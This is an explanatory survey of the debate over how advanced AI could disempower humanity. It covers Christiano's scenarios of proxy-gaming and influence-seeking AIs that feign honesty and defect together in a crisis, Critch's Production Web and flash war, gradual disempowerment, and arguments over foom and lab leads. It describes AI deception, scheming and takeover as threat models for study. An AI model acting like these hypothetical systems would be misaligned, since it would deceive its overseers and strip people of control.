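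People would notice some of this and choose better measures, which would work for a while. But as the systems became harder to understand, people would need AI to do the correcting too, and they would have to train that AI on something measurable. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile people really would be getting richer, so informed observers could disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The researcher Ben Garfinkel objected that societies have relied on more and more proxies since the Industrial Revolution, and life has got better. That record is reassuring about proxies that people can still understand and correct, but Christiano was worried about what happens when they no longer can, and there is little historical evidence on that either way.

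The second failure Christiano describes comes from how developers train AI. Training tries out a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence for its own purposes would also score well, because good performance is a way to gain influence. If developers favor systems that seem honest, an influence-seeker has a reason to seem honest. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. It might do so often, because many different goals lead to seeking influence and few match what developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seekers would appear by default.

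These systems would make themselves useful as long as people could recover from a widespread failure of automation. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might leave people too weak to recover. Some systems would stop cooperating, which would worsen the crisis and cause others to fail. Or, without any visible disaster, generals might find that the automated army ignored an order. No single system would need to be stronger than the rest of the world, because enough of them would act against people at about the same time.

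In the interview with Filan, Christiano explained why people might not fix the problem as smaller failures came up. He compared an AI to an employee who cares only about performance reviews. If the employee fakes a week's results, the employer can review the work a month later and penalize anything that turned out badly. This fixes the faking, and a longer review period fixes the next problem too, but the employee still cares only about the review. The remaining failure is that AI systems take control of the reviews, after which nobody can correct them. An employer who has fixed every earlier failure may have little reason to expect this one.

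Christiano had therefore changed the answers to the 2008 questions about speed and concentration, but left the answer to the third mostly the same. The disaster he described can take years and involve many systems, but it still happens because the systems' goals are not the ones people wanted. He acknowledged that in a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would occur inside one AI lab.

### Are smarter agents worse agents?

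Hanson, who had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that foom didn't fit what economists knew about growth, told Christiano that his story didn't fit what they knew about agents. An agent is someone whom another person, the principal, pays to act on their behalf. An agent who knows things the principal can't see may earn an "agency rent", a gain beyond the minimum needed to hire the agent. For example, a mechanic who bills five hours for a three-hour repair earns an agency rent. Hanson thought it plausible that the benefits and losses from delegation grow at roughly the same rate as agents do more. As he understood Christiano, the losses would eventually become so much larger than the benefits that people would be ruined.

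Hanson knew of no support in the very large economics literature for the claim that agency problems get worse when agents are smarter. Economists have found that these problems get worse when agents can hide more or coordinate more easily. Many of their models already assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. Hanson asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage a kingdom. It isn't obvious that the child does worse by hiring more capable people.

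In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents. He said it didn't. Ordinary rents could make AI systems collectively rich, and people might get richer too. He compared this to China's rise, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. The danger was that people would lose their share of influence over the future and might later have to fight the AIs for resources. Carlier and Davidson used an example to show why agency models don't capture this danger. If an agent uses its earnings to buy a gun and later shoots the principal, the shooting isn't an agency rent, though it is clearly a much greater loss.

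They also found that economists had rarely studied the relevant cases. After a long search, they knew of only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. In most models, the principal also knows everything the agent could do, and courts will enforce the contract. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model in which a principal pays for lower carbon dioxide emissions without knowing that one way to achieve them kills everyone. Economists would learn little from such a model because the result would follow so directly from the assumption, which may be why they seldom write them.

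Hanson replied that people can dismiss any theory by calling its models limited and sensitive to assumptions. He also denied having called the literature strong evidence against Christiano. He had claimed that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different has to argue for it.

That is reasonable, and intelligence alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. But Christiano also argued that training may select for agents that want influence. The child monarch is also a less comforting example than it looks, because a child can rely on courts and guards made up of other people. Even then, as Carlier and Davidson noted, guards have killed kings. If AIs did those jobs too, the child would need a reason to trust them as well. It is still unclear how much wealth AI agents could accumulate. Their work may be hard to monitor, which raises rents, but AIs are easy to copy, and competition among the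 copies would push rents down.

### Critch and the Production Web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), published two years after Christiano's post, tells stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or AI causing it. It begins with a table that classifies scenarios by the speed of takeoff and the number of dominant powers. Critch's stories belong in the multipolar column, and he left the unipolar column empty. The unipolar entries below are examples from the earlier debate.

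| | One dominant power | Several powers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | One company ends up in charge after years of progress | The Production Web |
| Fast takeoff | Yudkowsky's foom | A flash war, or a Production Web that forms within about two years |

Critch thought speed mattered less than what he called robust agent-agnostic processes. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere.

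In the first Production Web story, companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends business decisions. Companies without it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities trade more and more with each other, until together they can make nearly anything without outside help. Within a few years they retire most of their human workers on generous terms. They switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, which leaves auditors with little to examine. Antitrust law doesn't help either, because it is based on harm to consumers, who are getting excellent goods very cheaply. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

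Critch then varied who does what in the story, and in a second version software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so the others have to relax theirs or lose importance. A much faster version begins with automated organizations that broker deals in a new digital currency. Five months later they have arrangements with almost every major company, and by the second year three of them are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. The three organizations divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting each other.

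All four versions end the same way because competition keeps replacing slower producers, including people, with faster ones. Critch called this a control loop. He credited Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", in which companies no longer need people, as an influence, and Bostrom's multipolar economy had included some of the same pressures. Critch added the argument that aligning or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little, because another company would take over its role.

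He made the same point about war. Two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if attacked. One system wrongly reports an attack. In one version machines retaliate automatically, and in another human officers retaliate because they have orders to trust the report, but everyone dies in both. More reliable sensors would make this less likely, and so would an agreement to stop using threats of retaliation as a deterrent.

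Critch wrote all the variants to reach the same ending, so they explain the concept well but aren't evidence that the process is robust. A reviewer of the post on the forum LessWrong doubted one of their shared assumptions, that a large part of the economy always adopts the most efficient option. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. Critch could answer that the story only needs enough companies to automate eventually, but a delay would still give governments time to act while they have the power to. The reviewer admired the post and expected that more detailed scenarios could deal with most of these problems.

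### Whose interests would the companies serve?

Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments. If each company's AI is aligned with its shareholders, it will automate, trade and produce as efficiently as any other AI, but then use the proceeds for what the shareholders want, which presumably includes breathable air. Christiano asked at what point such a company would start acting against its own shareholders, and why its AI wouldn't warn the board.

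Critch answered with a story about a company's board. At first the automated chief executive checks in regularly with the directors to confirm it is doing what they want. The check-ins slow the company down, so the directors tell it to stop, even though it warns them that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely. Every board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree. Christiano replied that an AI which keeps its directors happy while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment.

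They were partly using the word "alignment" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The warning is apt if small errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, but a system that is trying to help might notice and correct many of its own. Another commenter pointed out that companies already maximize their share price in ways that can hurt shareholders, for example by polluting the places where those shareholders live. An AI that faithfully pursued the share price could do the same.

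They also disagreed about how much of a competitive disadvantage it would be to keep human values. Critch feared that those who wanted only to acquire more resources would outcompete everyone else. Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if the average saver puts away 99% of income and one group saves only 95%, the group's share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third. In either case, people could spend about five times as large a fraction of their income as their rivals and lose ground only gradually, provided nobody takes their property. Critch accepted that supporting people would be only a small disadvantage in the long run, but thought that ignoring their interests would bring a much larger advantage early on.

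Carl Shulman, who had argued in 2008 that a state could use loyal emulations to take over, sided with Christiano. A few governments control most of the world's economic and military power, and they regulate companies for reasons far less serious than extinction. He thought that governments with honest and capable AI advisers would learn of the danger and stop it. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would give up control of their technology until humanity went extinct, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

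Christiano's objection shows that the Production Web requires some misalignment, at least in the ordinary sense, but Critch had explained why boards might knowingly accept it. In Christiano's stories, the main problem is that people fail to align AI with their goals, and competition makes this failure harder to correct. For Critch, the main problem is competition, which may lead even people who know how to build better-aligned systems to choose faster ones. Shulman's answer works only if governments act while they still can and each believes its rivals will hold back too.

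### How far opinion had spread

In August 2020, before Critch published his stories, Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance how an AI catastrophe would most likely happen (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Seventy-five (56%) replied. Earlier surveys had mostly asked AI experts how likely such a catastrophe was. In one that Scott Alexander described in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, technical AI researchers put the probability at about 7%. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett instead asked respondents to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and to divide the probability among its possible causes.

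The options were a single hostile AI that quickly takes over (which the survey labeled "Superintelligence"), each of Christiano's two failures, a war that AI makes worse, deliberate misuse, and anything else. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%, and most of the ones respondents described had never appeared in public. Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and nearly two-thirds of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

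All the respondents came from a small field that already took these risks seriously, so the results are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. The questions also had flaws. For example, some respondents weren't sure whether to count a disaster that better AI could have prevented. The median respondent still gave a total of 50% to the single hostile AI and Christiano's two failures, so misaligned AI remained a major concern. But 69% said they now thought the older single-AI scenario less likely than they had in their first year in the field, though some of them may have lowered their estimate only because they expected another catastrophe to happen first.

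## Gradual loss of human influence and the continuing case for a fast takeoff: 2023 to 2026

### Institutions that no longer need people

Shulman had replied to Critch that governments would intervene before automated companies became dangerous. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments might lose their reason to intervene. In their account, people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved steadily and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

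Kulveit and colleagues started from the current economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of US output has gone to workers for more than a century, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and can pay for it because an employer wants that person's work. Kulveit and colleagues thought this arrangement gives people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees it will last.

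People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions can't function without their work. Kulveit and colleagues thought this dependence was easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Even the worst regimes relied on people, which left those people some influence, and such regimes eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet their people's basic needs.

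AI could end the economy's dependence on people. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person has to decide what to calculate. AI can increasingly do both. Companies that require human approval for every decision would fall behind, as in Critch's Production Web. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which speeds up the change.

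Once institutions stop needing people's work, the deliberate kinds of influence weaken too. A strike achieves little if the employer can do without the workers, and people without wages can't put much pressure on companies by shopping elsewhere. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to give its citizens a say. AI could also produce much of the art people see and even provide their companionship, which would give whoever runs it a way to shape what people want.

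Losing human influence in one area also makes it harder to regain in others. Voters might ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. If they succeed, they automate more and have more to spend.

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that people might grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrank toward zero, much as in Christiano's first scenario. In another outcome they described, AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people couldn't afford necessities.

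The premise that institutions serve people because they need them is plausible but too strong if taken literally. Governments seek retired people's votes and pay their pensions, although retirees do no paid work. But retirees earned those claims while the economy needed their labor, and today's workers expect to grow old too. Nobody knows whether governments would still honor such claims if the economy needed no one's labor.

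Making each AI obey its owner wouldn't be enough either, since the owner may be a company or ministry that no longer depends on the public. But AI systems that faithfully served ordinary people could warn them and help them organize.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew a related contrast between decisive risks, in which AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, and accumulative risks, in which smaller harms build up. Her main scenario combines manipulation, cyberattacks, biological threats, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. Together these harms weaken a society's ability to recover, until a chain of events causes it to collapse. The outcome Kulveit and colleagues described doesn't require a collapse and could occur even while the economy is booming.

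Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that both scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, whereas people would notice what was happening, argue about it and organize against it. Jedlička added that people act on what they believe. For example, depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by rushing to withdraw their money. People who expect AI to transform society might likewise cause an upheaval before that transformation happens. Jedlička called this upheaval a "social singularity".

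This criticism mainly challenges the premise that losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. It doesn't show that institutions would keep serving people they no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues had also argued that those who resist automation would lose out to those who don't. That explains why a company or country would be at a disadvantage if it resisted alone, but not why governments couldn't hold all of them to the same rules.

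A general strike loses nearly all its power once employers no longer need workers, so opposition would help most early on, when AI might still be making most people richer. Conflict could also speed up the loss of human influence if a government that feared unrest automated its police.

### Byrnes and a new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, doubts that this transition will be gradual. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting human-written text, will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to arrive suddenly, probably within 5 to 25 years, from a different kind of AI that learns more like a human brain.

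Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design fits in a fairly small genome, yet it went on to invent farming, science and computers without any redesign. He concluded that a relatively simple learning method with these abilities must exist and that researchers haven't found it yet. Language models became useful quickly by imitating people, but an AI using this method would have to work things out for itself, so most of the effort would go into getting it to do anything impressive. After that, he expected progress to resemble that of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games and needed little extra work to go from skilled human play to far beyond it.

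Byrnes guessed that the remaining step to superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research, while *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast based on language models, assumed millions of person-years. Byrnes thought the step would take two years at most, and that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. In Bostrom's formula, many people who expect a fast takeoff think that research effort will grow faster than the difficulty of making progress. Byrnes instead thinks the difficulty will be low, so the takeoff could be fast and local without recursive self-improvement.

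Christiano usually replies to such arguments that if a much better method were available, someone would already have found it. Byrnes answered that good ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can go unnoticed for a long time. He also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove it in November 2026. Byrnes expects language models to be little more than handy tools in the search for a new kind of AI, and the proof makes that harder to believe. If the models turn out to be essential to that search, the labs with the best ones will have an advantage over the obscure researchers he worries about.

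Another objection came from a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1*, who pointed out that the core of a modern language model can be explained in about thirty pages, yet took many years of research to develop. Byrnes had challenged skeptics to name a bottleneck that would let the new AI look impressive but keep it from becoming superintelligent until researchers had put in hundreds of person-years of work. He couldn't think of one, but his inability to do so is weak evidence about a technology nobody has built.

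In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (February 2026), Byrnes withdrew his earlier claim that language models would "plateau" and said he would probably not have guessed how much they could do. He still thought they had a basic limitation. Humans built up language, science and a world economy over thousands of years with no outside help, and he doubted that millions of language models in a sealed box could do the same. A proof of a famous conjecture doesn't settle this, because his claim is about building new ideas on top of one another indefinitely. But the more original work language models do, the less reason there is to think that superintelligence will require a different kind of AI.

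### How much can intelligence speed things up?

A sudden jump in intelligence might not bring an equally sudden jump in power, because new technologies need testing. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modeled this with an agent that makes discoveries by choosing which hypotheses to test. With probability β the agent picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress, the chance of choosing a productive one is

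π = β + (1 − β)r

A smarter agent's advantage is its π divided by the other agent's. Suppose one hypothesis in a hundred is productive. An agent with β = 0.9 then makes a useful choice 90.1% of the time, and one with β = 0.1 makes one 10.9% of the time, so the smarter agent progresses about 8.3 times as fast. The advantage can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9, however rare productive hypotheses become.

In Luuk's simulations, the smarter of these two agents had an advantage of 1.8 to 8.9 times, which was smallest when there were few bad ideas to avoid. Slow experiments mattered more than intelligence. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. Requiring outside approval for some steps cut the smarter agent's advantage in digital work from 8.6 times to 2.8.

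The cap of 9 follows from setting the ordinary agent's β at 0.1, not from a measurement of what superintelligence could do. Luuk also tried a baseline that gives a cap of 1,000. The model leaves out competition and how one discovery can become a tool for making the next, both of which were central to the 2008 debate.

Luuk's point about experiments is stronger, and is a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent and build advanced nanotechnology within days. It is a weaker objection to an AI rapidly improving itself, because AI research happens mostly on computers, although large training runs still take time. Luuk accepted that digital work could move much faster, and that an AI might exploit weaknesses in existing infrastructure without inventing new technology.

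### Does the case for danger need foom?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argued that developers don't know how to give AI the goals they intend, that almost any superintelligence would want power, and that humanity gets only one chance to align it. Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible* (2025) that their whole case rested on an intelligence explosion they barely mentioned. She thought people would have more than one chance if AI improved continuously.

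A defender of the book replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that the argument about goals and power doesn't depend on speed. In the book's scenario, the AI can't improve itself much until well after it has disempowered humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote that they could have told a story about thousands of AIs waiting for the right moment to strike. The defender compared superintelligence to an asteroid heading for Earth. Earlier space missions would teach useful lessons, but a failed attempt to deflect the asteroid would still kill everyone.

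In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that she had used "foom" carelessly, but maintained that the book's scenario makes sense only if the first dangerous AI differs radically from the systems before it.

Another reader went further and denied that any single system would take over. This reader expected AIs to take on more responsibility gradually, while developers release imperfect systems, see what goes wrong and fix the next version, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved. Someone else replied that the claim that people get only one chance is about the first failure they can't recover from, whichever system causes it.

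So the number of chances depends on whether people can still undo a failure. A distributed takeoff helps if different AIs fail at different times, but it helps much less if most of the world uses copies of a few models, because a flaw in one model could make all its copies fail together. Developers may also learn less from early systems than they hope, since an AI too weak to take over has little reason to try. They can only fix the next version if somebody still has the power and incentive to replace the current one, which Kulveit and colleagues gave reasons to doubt. The danger therefore doesn't require foom, but without foom, Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction is much harder to justify.

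### How the 2008 predictions have fared

In 2023 a writer on the forum LessWrong went through the debate and scored the predictions that later events had tested.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | Who did better, according to the 2023 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
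| Can AI projects easily use each other's advances? | Mostly not | Yes, as designs become standardized | Hanson |
| How much does computing power matter? | Much less than algorithms | A great deal | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge humans have built up? | Much less than Hanson thought | Yes | Unclear |

The reviewer judged Hanson's record slightly better overall, mainly on the question of how much computing power AI would need. Yudkowsky had estimated that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer, but progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing power. Hanson was also right that AI designs would converge. In 2008 every project seemed to have its own design, but by 2023 most leading systems were transformers, a type of neural network, and an improvement to one could often help the others.

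Yudkowsky thinks events have supported his side of the debate more than he expected. He remembers Hanson expecting AI to need separate work for each subject, but simple designs became surprisingly general as developers added computing power. He recalled telling Hanson that humans can design cars without a special part of the brain for it, though the reviewer searched the published debate for this argument and couldn't find it. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that AI had gained abilities quickly without recursive self-improvement, which made it more plausible that AI would spend some time at roughly human level before any foom.

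Several readers disputed the scores. Some pointed out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so a good enough model might still fit on a modest computer. Others noted that labs usually train each new model from scratch and discard much of what the old one learned, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Hanson's praise for Cyc also suggests that he would not have predicted one simple network doing so many jobs. The reviewer acknowledged that much of the scoring depends on how one reads loosely worded claims.

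Yudkowsky was closer to right about how general a simple design could be and about AI arriving before emulations. Hanson was closer on the questions that bear most directly on local takeoff: how much computing power and money a project needs, and whether rivals can copy it. Christiano observed that the original debate was about a small group taking over the world, while people now ask whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion. A company that large would need to grow far less than a small group would to take over the world.

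### Leads and leaks in 2026

Current evidence on public models mostly supports Hanson's expectation that leaks and shared methods would keep the leader's margin small. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on an index that combines many benchmarks, up from a previous best of 169. Epoch had estimated in September that the record was rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain represented roughly four months of progress. But about a week after the model's release, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

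Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the leaders, as Sebastian Raschka discussed in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese labs have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with those labs called it one factor among several. Distillation lets a rival learn from a model's answers without stealing its files, a kind of copying that neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky considered in detail in 2008.

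However, rivals can't distill a model they have no access to. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Public rankings could then miss the most important gap, which is between the leading companies' internal models and their rivals' models.

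AI already does a growing share of the research at leading labs, so a secret model could also help its owner build the next one. If this made a lab work twice as fast as its rivals, its lead would grow each year by as much progress as the rivals make in a year. But doing a large share of the work doesn't necessarily produce such a speed-up. If AI did 80% of a project instantly and the remaining 20% took as long as before, the project would go five times as fast, and further improvements to the automated part would add nothing. Slow experiments and limited computing power could easily account for the remaining part.

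The lab would also have to be the only one with such a model, but Axios described two such labs. If both kept their best systems to themselves, a few companies could get far ahead of everyone else while staying close to each other. That outcome would fall between Yudkowsky's single winner and the broad economy of competitors that Hanson expected.
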